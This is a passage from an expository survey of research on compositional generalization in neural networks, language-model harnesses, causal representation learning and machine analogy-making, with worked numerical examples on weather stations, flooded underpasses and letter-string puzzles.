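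Different sequences of functions can give the same output. Suppose one function keeps only the vowels, another returns the most frequent letter, and a third sorts letters alphabetically. Applying them to "banana" in that order gives "a". So does finding the most frequent letter, then sorting, then keeping the vowels. A network that has learned the first sequence as a single block can therefore answer correctly for the second without combining anything. This shortcut fails on "pepper", where the first sequence gives "e" and the second gives nothing. Pruthi and colleagues call sequences with the same overall effect composition equivalent. To be cautious, they grouped sequences together if their outputs matched on as few as 1% of 1,000 random strings.

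They also ran a version with random letter-substitution tables, in which no two sequences were equivalent. The direct models scored exactly 0% on new sequences, even those of only two functions, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. With the string functions, in sequences of six, the direct models scored 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when every test sequence had one. These scores depend heavily on how strictly researchers define equivalence. If two sequences count as equivalent only when they agree on at least 95% of strings, the direct models score 84% on a test that supposedly has no equivalents in training, because sequences with weaker overlaps are still in it.

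Step-by-step models have their own weakness. Both kinds of model did worse when functions tended to occupy different positions in training and test, which Pruthi and colleagues call a shift in module coverage. They measure it as

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL( P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ) )

where k is the number of positions, Tⱼ is the function in position j, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the test frequencies differ from the training frequencies. Suppose two functions each come first in half of the test sequences, but one of them came first in 90% of the training sequences. For that position the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the frequencies matched, and infinite if one of the functions never came first in training. Accuracy fell steadily as this measure rose. A model may therefore apply a function correctly in third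 place and get it wrong in first place.

Pruthi and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a larger model, Llama3-8B, which they trained further to predict the output of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its accuracy on a function rose substantially when the training included other programs that compute it, but only slightly when it didn't. This experiment is less conclusive because the researchers couldn't control length or coverage with real programs.

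It is also hard to know which combinations a large language model has not seen, since outsiders rarely have access to its training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid this problem by not holding out any examples for testing. Their rule turns a four-letter string into a four-by-four grid, with each letter controlling four cells. They show the model all 16 possible examples and ask it for a Python program that reproduces them. A program that handles each letter separately needs only a short table, while one that doesn't has to list every example. The score runs from 0 for a full list to 100 for the shortest table, with a penalty for errors.

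OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for randomly scattered cells. Its programs for the scattered cells were almost always correct, but they did little more than list the examples. The rule was equally compositional in all four layouts, so o3-mini evidently found the parts only when they were conveniently arranged. Newer models may do better.

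SCAN is also limited because its commands spell out the actions and their order, and the actions barely affect one another. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces TranSGrid, a task without these simplifications. The network receives two six-by-six boards of digits and has to find a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. Any sequence that works counts as correct. The moves shift or swap rows and columns, or rotate two-by-two blocks, so a later move can undo or obscure an earlier one.

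Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples with solutions of one to nine moves. The largest had 88 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of current language models. It solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set but only 55.3% of the TranSGrid problems, many of which contained groups of moves that partly cancel out. Among the third of those problems with the longest solutions, it solved 15.8%. The gap also appeared for solutions of nine moves or fewer, so length alone doesn't explain it.

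Two easier versions of the test help show where the difficulty lies. The largest model's score rose to 78.4% when the moves acted on separate parts of the board, but only to 65.3% when the researchers supplied every move except the last. In the second version, it also reached 78.4% if one correct answer among eight candidates was enough. These results are therefore stronger evidence against tests with little interaction between actions than against tests that reveal the actions. If cancelling moves were rare in the training examples, that may also explain part of the gap.

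### Separated factors

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that networks failed to recombine factors even when their inputs were perfectly disentangled, meaning that each factor was represented separately. Many researchers had expected disentangled representations to be enough for recombination. Each network received a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate neurons and had to draw an image with a blurred spot at (x, y). The training images included every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a square region in the middle.

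When the researchers asked for a spot in the missing region, the networks typically drew several spots, lined up with the correct x or the correct y. They were overlaying images from training. To see where the separation broke down, Liang and colleagues scored each layer:

factorization = 1 − |g_xy| / ( |g_xx| + |g_yy| )

Here g_xx and g_yy measure how strongly the layer's activity responds to small changes in x and in y, and g_xy measures how much the two responses overlap. A layer that keeps x and y fully separate scores 1. The score fell in deeper layers, so the networks were mixing x and y again as they turned the input into an image.

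One remedy was to add training images of stripes, with a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y. Networks trained only on stripes drew a cross at positions they had never seen, and a few spot images then taught them to draw only the intersection. For images N pixels wide, the training data needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to N with stripes and to N³ with spots alone.

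The other remedy forced the network to turn each factor into a simple pattern in the image before combining the patterns. Without the penalties that kept the patterns simple, the networks had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. Liang and colleagues don't claim that either remedy will work outside their toy task.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, offer a mathematical explanation for failures of this kind. They study kernel models, in which the representation stays fixed and training adjusts only a final weighted sum. For an input with two components, z₁ and z₂, the output of such a model has the form

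f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term stores whatever is specific to the pair, which lets the model fit any training data. A pair that wasn't in training has no such term, so the model can only add the values of its parts.

A model that scores unseen pairs by adding a value for each item can't judge whether two items belong to the same group. If A belongs with B, and D with E, the model can't accept (A, B) and (D, E) while rejecting (A, E) and (D, B). In the same way, a neuron that adds weights for colour and shape can't pick out only black circles and white triangles.

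The model can go wrong even when adding is correct. If the correct value for a training pair is 5, the model might store 4 in the parts and 1 in the pair term. Its output will then be correct for that pair but too low for new pairs made from the same parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and they found that their theory also captures the behaviour of deep networks, including Vision Transformers, on similar tasks.

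### Separate modules

If separating the information isn't enough, a designer might also divide the network into modules. Salatiello's survey found that modular networks recombine parts well mainly when their designers know the structure of the task. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learned task A, then task B, and then returned to A. In each task, the network had to place six plants on a dial, once for summer and once for winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two positions. The angle in task B was the same as in A, slightly different or very different. The study compared a network with a single group of 50 units to one with two 25-unit modules, one for each task, that fed a shared output layer.

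The researchers also varied the size of the initial weights. When these are large, a network's activity varies in many independent directions, and learning changes its internal representations relatively little. When they are small, the activity settles into a few directions that learning shapes strongly. The two designs performed about equally well with large initial weights. With small ones, the single network lost much of its accuracy on task A after learning a very different task B, while the modular network kept it.

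This benefit isn't recombination. Korte and colleagues sent each task's inputs to its own module, so the network didn't have to discover the division, and learning B could change little of what it had learned for A. The modular network also showed little transfer from A to B, where reusing knowledge would have helped. Korte and colleagues add that the size of the initial weights affects both the number of directions and how learning proceeds, so the number of directions may not have caused the difference.

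### Composition in the program around the model

Designers can also leave much of the combining to a harness, the ordinary code around a language model that controls what text the model receives and carries out its actions. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that a suitable harness can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones.

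In ReAct, a common design, the prompt contains everything that has happened so far. It grows with every action, and after a long run it may be unlike anything the model saw in training. A harness called a Recursive Language Model, or RLM, keeps prompts short. Suppose the task is to count how many of 10,000 customer questions are about a place:

1. The harness stores the questions as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives the task and can look at short extracts, but the full text never enters its prompt.
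2. The main model writes a program that divides the questions into batches of, say, 50.
3. The program sends each batch to a separate model call, whose prompt contains only those 50 questions and an instruction to label them.
4. The program counts the labels, and the main model returns the total.

With 80,000 questions, the same program makes 1,600 calls instead of 200, but no call has a longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution", meaning that each one is the kind of input the model can handle, even if the whole task is not.

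To test the idea, they trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The largest jump was from texts of at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to texts of 2 to 4 million. The bare model often did better than the harnesses on the short tasks, but much of its improvement didn't carry over to the long ones. The RLM improved more slowly, and its scores on long tasks closely followed those in training. Its strategies also carried over between subjects. For example, training it to find texts in a similar writing style made it better at finding analogous mathematics problems.

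Other harnesses were less consistent. In a design based on CodeAct, the main model could write code to process the stored text, but the code couldn't call other models. This worked well when code alone could solve the problem, as in tracing links through a graph, but poorly when every passage needed to be read and judged. Pi, a harness for coding agents, could delegate work to other model calls, but the model learned strategies that suit short texts, such as reading fixed portions or writing out long lists by hand. These strategies stopped working on longer texts.

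Zhang and colleagues then built RLM-27B from a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B. For each of eight benchmarks with long inputs, Claude Opus 5.5 designed easier synthetic tasks that had different content but called for the same strategy. Some of these tasks even used ready-made answers in place of real model calls. The researchers trained RLM-27B on about 9,500 recorded solutions and compared its average score on the benchmarks with those of other systems:

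| System based on Qwen3.8-27B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bare model | 30.5 |
| Pi | 34.9 |
| Code without calls to other models | 36.5 |
| RLM, no extra training | 46.1 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on the six short tasks | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B | 58.5 |

The 26.9% gain that Zhang and colleagues report is a relative increase from 46.1 to 58.5, or 12.4 points. The score of 58.5 is nearly double the bare model's, and more than half of the improvement over the bare model comes from the harness, before any extra training. RLM-27B also used about half as many tokens as the untrained RLM.

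The 12.4-point gain probably overstates how much the method would help on an unforeseen task, because Opus designed the synthetic tasks with the benchmarks in mind. Training on the six short tasks, which weren't tailored to the benchmarks, added only 2.4 points. The weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B did worse with a harness, averaging 15.3 in an untrained RLM and 22.6 by itself, so a model that divides tasks badly may be better off without one.

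Another experiment chained four tasks, with each correct answer unlocking the next. RLM-27B completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through all four tasks in a single run. A hint to start a fresh run for each remaining part of the chain reduced this to 47.2%, but training on examples of that strategy raised it to 77.5%. The harness already let the model divide the work, but the model had to learn when to do so.

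These results show that much of the composition can happen in the program around a model instead of in its weights. A Python variable can hold any text, and a loop applies the same operation to every item, so the program's parts are independent in a way that networks often fail to learn. The model still has to divide the problem sensibly and answer the smaller questions correctly.

Whether familiarity explains the success is less clear. Zhang and colleagues treat a call as familiar if the model can handle it reliably, which makes the explanation partly circular. They show that the main model's actions on long tasks resemble its successful actions in training, and that the small calls remained accurate on a benchmark where the researchers could check them. But Pi's actions also resembled successful training runs on that benchmark, and it still did badly on the longer version.

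The method also needs tasks that can be split into independent parts. The benchmarks mostly involve finding, ranking or labelling passages, which a program can hand out in batches. A TranSGrid puzzle would be much harder to split, because the effect of each move depends on the moves before it.

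## What does causal structure add to reusable knowledge?

Knowledge is reusable only if it stays true when conditions change, and many statistical patterns don't. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of storks, whose frequency predicts birth rates in Europe reasonably well, even though adding storks would not raise the birth rate. A causal mechanism, meaning the way a variable depends on its direct causes, is a better candidate for reuse because it often stays the same when other parts of the world change.

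### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues consider weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Let A be a station's altitude and T its average temperature. The joint distribution of the two can take either of these forms:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so P(A) differs between them. But air cools with height in much the same way in both countries, so P(T | A), the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, can transfer from Austria to Switzerland nearly unchanged. The other factorization, P(T)P(A | T), has no such reusable factor, because both P(T) and P(A | T) depend on the altitudes of the stations.

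A causal model extends this to any number of variables:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

Each factor in the formula represents one mechanism. The formula holds if the causal arrows form no loops and the model includes every common cause of its variables.

The principle of independent causal mechanisms adds that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone work out the rest. The variables may still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle. It holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of its causal factors. They trace the idea partly to Herbert Simon, who proposed that the true causal order is the one that stays the same when background conditions change.

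### A chain of three variables

Suppose heavy rain can flood an underpass, and a flooded underpass can delay a bus. Each of the three events either happens or doesn't, and rain affects the bus only through the flood. A full table of probabilities needs seven numbers, because there are eight combinations and their probabilities add up to one. A causal model needs five: one for rain, two for the flood (with and without rain) and two for the delay (with and without a flood). For a chain of 20 such variables, the causal model needs 39 numbers and the table needs 1,048,575.

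Now the city enlarges the drains. In the causal form, only the two numbers for flooding change. In the table, all eight entries do.

This advantage doesn't come from the small number of parameters alone. A model with the arrows reversed, from lateness to flood to rain, also has five numbers and fits the original data perfectly. But the new drains change all of them:

| Model | Probability | Old drains | New drains |
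|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | rain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causal | flood, if rain | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Causal | flood, if no rain | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Causal | late, if flood | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | late, if no flood | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reversed | late | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Reversed | flood, if late | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | flood, if on time | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | rain, if flood | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | rain, if no flood | 0.40 | 0.44 |

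A model with less to relearn should learn faster, at least in some cases. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a single cause and effect and finds that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when an intervention changes the cause.

The example assumes that nobody responds to the new drains. If the bus company shortens its timetable because the road floods less often, the mechanism that determines lateness changes too. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that no agents are involved, since agents change their behaviour when they know its consequences have changed. Independence is therefore a safer assumption for weather and drains than for markets.

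### Seeing a flood and causing one

A commuter who sees the underpass flooded can infer that it probably rained. With the old drains, rain and a flood occur together on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of mornings, and floods occur on 25%, so the probability of rain given a flood is 0.8.

Suppose instead that engineers flood the underpass to test its pumps. This is an intervention, written do(flood). To compute its effects, we delete the factor for flooding, because rain no longer determines whether the underpass floods, and keep the other mechanisms:

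P(rain, late | do(flood)) = P(rain) × P(late | flood)

The probability of rain is now 0.5, the same as on any other morning, and the probability of a late bus is 0.9. Conditioning and intervening give different answers about rain but the same answer about the bus, because in this example rain delays the bus only by flooding the underpass. They would also give different answers about the bus if storms both flooded the underpass and blew trees onto the route.

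The reversed model gets both answers wrong because it treats the flood as an effect of lateness. It predicts that flooding the underpass leaves the chance of a late bus at 0.3 and raises the chance of rain to 0.8. The two models differ only in their predictions about what happens when somebody intervenes, so a passive observer could not tell which one is correct.

Models trained to forecast can be poor at predicting the effects of actions. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) describes tests of pretrained forecasting models on two physical devices whose behaviour is known from experiments. When the load on the intake fan of a small wind tunnel was changed, the models predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect on pressure. When the red lamp in a light tunnel was changed, they predicted 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect.

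### Identifiability

A causal model is identifiable if only one model fits the data and assumptions, apart from unimportant differences such as the order of the variables. The rain example isn't identifiable from observations alone, since both directions fit. Observations can sometimes identify all or part of a larger graph, because different arrows can imply different patterns of independence.

The problem is harder when nobody supplies the variables. A camera above the underpass records pixels, with no entries for "rain" or "flood". Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover both the variables and the causal arrows between them from such raw data.

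The earlier two-neuron network mixes colour c and shape s into (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2. If c and s are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the two mixtures are also independent and follow the same distribution. Either pair therefore explains any number of images equally well.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations produce new factors with the same joint distribution, where each new factor depends on every old one. A method that uses only the observations can't determine which set of factors is correct.

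They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They found no evidence that disentangled representations let a network learn later tasks from fewer examples. Disentanglement is still possible in practice despite the theorem, but success depends on assumptions that happen to suit both the method and the data.

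Interventions can supply some of the missing information. If someone repaints the objects, c changes by itself, but both mixtures change. A method that assumes each intervention affects a single variable can therefore rule out the mixtures. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises several such results, including one for linear models by Squires and colleagues (2023). They showed that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, which cuts that variable off from its usual causes, is enough to recover the model, and that in the worst case fewer are not enough. Other methods use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, or sequences that record which variable changed at each step.

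According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), natural variation between environments can identify both the hidden variables and their relationships, provided the model restricts what may change. One such restriction is that only a few causal mechanisms change between environments (sparse mechanism shifts). An agent that can act can also run experiments and revise its causal hypotheses.

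Even a successful method typically returns unnamed variables in an arbitrary order and on an arbitrary scale. Someone still has to work out what each variable represents, such as that the third one is temperature.

### Results beyond toy data

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a light tunnel, a box containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarizing filters, light sensors and a camera. They set the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the two filter angles, so they knew the true values of all five causes. An ordinary network trained with those values could recover all five from the images. None of the three methods, which had to work without them, did so consistently.

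One method received 60,000 images, with interventions on each cause in turn. Its mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the recovered variables match the true ones, was 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones. Its causal graphs for the real images also varied widely from run to run. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise, which violates the method's assumption that identical settings always produce identical images.

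Another method looks for causes that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the lamp's colours by comparing images with light readings, but failed to recover the filter angles even when the second measurement was a nearly direct reading of the angle. The third method, CITRIS, learned from sequences labelled with the cause that had changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated data, so real-world noise can't fully explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues couldn't determine how much unsuitable assumptions and unsuccessful training each contributed to these two methods' failures.

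The light tunnel tests only whether a method can recover the causes of images. It doesn't test assumptions about how causes affect one another in nature, because the researchers chose the settings themselves. Still, a method that fails on a system as simple as a lamp and two filters is unlikely to work on one as complex as a hospital.

Finding causal links is easier when the variables are given, as they are in two recent papers. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses the same kind of light tunnel to look for the five causes of a light reading among 11 measured variables, with data from 19 interventions and one reference condition. It reports that its methods were effective, whereas a competing neural method found none of the causes. *CDFM* (2026) describes a model that learned causal discovery entirely from synthetic examples and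 then performed well on light-tunnel data.

Work on learning the variables still relies heavily on simulation. The two versions of the method in *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) achieved correlation scores of 0.94 to 0.96 on synthetic data, but the paper uses real data only to test forecasting. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers a compromise, with realistic simulated images and videos whose true causes are known. On that benchmark, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports that one method's representation predicted the true variables well (a score of 0.92) but still mixed them together, with its individual parts scoring only 0.36 for how well they matched the variables.

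Climate research provides a more ambitious application. *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) trains a fast imitation of a climate simulator, with one hidden variable for global temperature and 48 for regions, on the historical period and two emissions scenarios. When run for 85 years under a third scenario with stronger warming, the model captured the stronger trend but overestimated it. Holding carbon dioxide and methane at their 2015 levels reduced the warming. Adding black carbon over East Asia warmed the region, and adding sulphur dioxide cooled it, as expected from physics.

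The designers built in some of this structure by letting greenhouse gases act only through the global variable and aerosols only through regional ones, and by training the global variable to match the true global temperature. The model also isn't guaranteed to separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of methane. Its regions depend on the assumption that each point on the map belongs to just one hidden variable, which *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) calls strong. Nobody has a true causal graph of the atmosphere to check the result against.

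The usual assumptions about interventions don't hold in biology. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most theories require an intervention on every hidden variable. One widely used dataset has about 284 perturbations, while each cell has more than 19,000 measured genes. Their model, PerturbedVAE, therefore uses untreated cells as a reference to separate cell activity that stays the same from activity that responds to a perturbation. It learns from changes to single genes and then predicts the effects of changing two at once, and Jiang and colleagues report substantial improvements on unseen pairs. This tests recombination, but good predictions don't establish that the hidden variables are the cell's actual causes.

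### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently large range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. So an AI system can't avoid the difficulty of learning causal models if it has to make good decisions under such a range of changes.

The proof considers an agent's choices under many interventions and finds the points at which its choice changes. Suppose a commuter values a punctual bus at 1, a late bus at 0 and walking at 0.55. The commuter should walk if the bus has more than a 45% chance of being late. The commuter then learns that engineers will flood the underpass with probability q, and that otherwise a dispatcher will make sure the bus is on time. The bus will therefore be late with probability q × P(late | flood). If the commuter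 always chooses well and switches to walking at q = 0.5, then P(late | flood) must be 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Other combinations of interventions reveal the remaining probabilities and the arrows in the causal graph.

In general, the agent's best choices under all mixtures of such interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider regret, the difference between the best achievable expected utility and the agent's own. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

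The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe, although it may know which intervention has taken place. The best decision must sometimes depend on the environment. The theorem also excludes rare, finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome fluctuates but not its average. The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its utility, which rules out most planning and control. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect those variables.

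An agent that meets weaker requirements may need to know less. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. For example, an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of each action doesn't need to learn how its actions change the environment. So the theorem doesn't imply that a successful language model has a complete causal model of anything. It would have one only if it still succeeded under a very wide range of interventions.

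The theorem also leaves open how readable the agent's knowledge is. Richens and Everitt recover the causal model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. A vast table listing the right decision for every intervention would contain the same information as the model, but it would have no separate part for flooding or lateness. Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract interpretable causal models from capable systems, but their method requires testers to know which variables to change and to observe the agent's decisions under many interventions. Their demonstration used 1,000 simulated environments with two yes-or-no variables each. In a larger environment, the extracted graph might be accurate but too large for anyone to follow.

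### Causal structure in the world and in the model

A causal model can be easy to interpret, but only if people know what its variables stand for. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) include causal models among those whose composition makes them interpretable once people assign meanings to their parts. They also warn against confusing a network's own causal structure with that of the subject it models.

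Suppose a program estimates the chance of rain from reports of late buses. Using the probabilities for the old drains, it returns 0.70 when the bus is late and about 0.41 when it is on time. Changing the report from "on time" to "late" raises the estimate, so lateness causes the answer about rain within the program, although in the world rain makes buses late. The program can be accurate and its workings perfectly clear, but anyone who mistook the causal links inside the program for those in the weather would wrongly conclude that delaying buses causes rain.

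The same distinction matters for the bank's loan system. If the decider relies on the applicant's postcode, changing the postcode on the form changes the decision, even if moving house would not make the applicant any more able to repay. An applicant contesting a refusal needs to know what caused the system's decision, while a bank that wants to know whether debt advice would prevent defaults needs to know what causes people to default. Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal parts to find out what they do, but such tests show how the network reaches its answer, not whether the world works that way.

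## Do reusable parts make analogy possible?

A meteorologist who uses Austrian weather records to predict Swiss temperatures is still dealing with altitude and air, whereas an analogy applies knowledge to a subject with different parts. A teacher who compares the atom with the solar system doesn't expect students to transfer the sun's color or heat, but wants them to reuse a pattern of relations in which light things circle a heavy thing that attracts them.

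Cognitive scientists usually define analogy as a mapping between the relations in two subjects, rather than a similarity in their surface features. An orange looks more like the sun than an atomic nucleus does, but it doesn't help explain orbits because nothing orbits it.

### Structure mapping

The best-known version of this idea is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. An attribute describes one object ("the sun is yellow"), while a relation connects two or more ("the sun attracts the planet"). A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve". According to Gentner, people interpreting an analogy ignore most attributes and prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she called systematicity. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but students leave this relation out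 of the analogy because heat doesn't keep the planets in orbit.

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (1989). It compares two lists of statements in logical notation. Here is a simplified example in ordinary English:

| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| The sun is heavier than the planet | The nucleus is heavier than the electron |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
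| The planet attracts the sun | |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve | |

1. **Local matches.** The engine pairs statements that contain the same relation and notes which objects would correspond. "The sun attracts the planet" pairs with "the nucleus attracts the electron", which matches the sun with the nucleus. But "the planet attracts the sun" pairs with the same statement about the atom, and that matches the planet with the nucleus.
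2. **Consistent mappings.** The engine combines local matches into the largest sets that don't contradict one another. Each object may have only one counterpart, and statements match only if their parts do. Two mappings remain. One matches the sun with the nucleus and covers three statements about the atom; the other matches the planet with the nucleus and covers one.
3. **Preference for connected systems.** The engine scores each mapping. A match between higher-order relations also raises the scores of the relations they connect, so three relations joined by a cause beat three unrelated ones. The atom's list contains no causal statement, so in this case the first mapping wins simply because it has more matches.
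4. **Candidate inferences.** The engine looks for statements about the solar system that connect to the winning mapping but have no counterpart. It finds the causal statement, substitutes the atom's parts, and proposes that the nucleus's attraction causes the electron to revolve.

This requires reusable parts. The engine can match "attracts" across the two lists only because the relation stays the same whatever fills its roles. Smolensky's tensor products provide this kind of role binding. A representation with one indivisible code for "the sun attracting a planet" would have no separate "attracts" for the engine to match.

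### Where a mapping breaks

A candidate inference is only a guess. Suppose the first list also included planets attracting one another. This fact belongs to the same gravitational system as the others, so the engine might well propose that electrons attract one another, but electrons repel one another. The engine can't detect this mistake from the structure of the two lists, because the inference fits the pattern.

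The philosopher Mary Hesse gave terms for such cases in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) explain in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that a positive analogy consists of the properties that two things share. A negative analogy consists of properties that only one of them has, or that take a different form in each. Hesse also described a neutral analogy, which consists of properties that nobody has yet been able to classify as positive or negative. Predictions come from the neutral analogy, and testing them moves its properties into one of the other two.

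When the atom is compared to the solar system, the heavy centre belongs to the positive analogy and the repulsion between electrons to the negative one. Orbital stability was a more serious problem. A planet can circle the sun for billions of years, but under classical physics an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and spiral inward almost at once. Niels Bohr's 1913 model therefore had to restrict electrons to certain orbits, using rules that do not apply to planets.

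Hesse also distinguished horizontal relations, which compare the properties of two things, from vertical relations between the properties of a single thing. Ratti and Zuchowski illustrate horizontal relations with the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that life on other planets was a reasonable guess because they resemble the Earth in several ways. The strength of his argument depends on the vertical relation between those shared properties and life on Earth. If they aren't what allows life to flourish here, listing more of them adds little support. An analogy used for prediction therefore needs a sound causal model of its source as well as a good match between source and target.

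### Building the representation

The engine's success with the atom depends heavily on how the two lists were written. Somebody had to describe gravity and electrical force with the same word, "attracts", and leave out hundreds of irrelevant facts. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected in 1992 that most of the difficulty lies in producing such descriptions. A person who can already describe the atom and the solar system in matching terms has nearly found the analogy, which leaves little for the program to do.

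Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell designed Copycat, a program that had to build its own descriptions, though only of short strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *mrrjjj* change to? Replacing the last letter with its successor gives *mrrjjk*. Treating the three *j*s as a group gives *mrrkkk*. A solver might also notice that the groups have lengths one, two and three, a sequence like *abc*, and lengthen the last group to get *mrrjjjj*. Group length is irrelevant in *abc*, so a description of that string written in advance would probably omit it.

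Copycat runs many small procedures in a partly random order. Each looks for one kind of structure, such as two neighbouring letters in alphabetical order, a group of identical letters or a correspondence between the strings. The structures they find make related concepts, such as "successor" or "group", more active, and active concepts steer the later search. The program also tracks a "temperature", which is high while the structures fit together badly. High temperature makes its choices more random, so it is more likely to abandon a poor description and try another. Copycat therefore describes the strings and maps them onto each other at the same time, and different runs can give different answers.

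Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied in 1998 that one program can build descriptions and another can compare them, each using the other's results. They could also point out that Copycat's designers had supplied concepts such as "successor" by hand. This is fair, but it doesn't remove the objection, because although their system and Copycat both start with hand-built parts, Copycat has to work out which ones matter for each problem.

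### The dispute over language models

Language models don't receive lists of relations, so they must build suitable representations themselves to solve analogies. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings like Copycat's. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem.

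Critics suspected that the model had seen similar problems in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, invented a new alphabetical order and changed some problems to skip a letter, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on 263 people and on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They rearranged between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. In one alphabet, *b* and *u* are swapped. If *aucd* changes to *auce*, then *qrst* should change to *qrsb*, because *b* now follows *t*.

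On simple problems, people did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On complex problems, people and models both did poorly even with the normal alphabet, so the difference was smaller. Lewis and Mitchell also altered puzzles in which a grid of digits follows a pattern and one cell is blank. Moving the blank away from its usual corner lowered the models' accuracy but not people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. In a third test, which asked for the story most analogous to a given one, the order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

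Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that solving problems with a rearranged alphabet requires careful counting, a known weakness of language models. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it typically used to find each letter's position, its accuracy rose to about the human level. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell reported.

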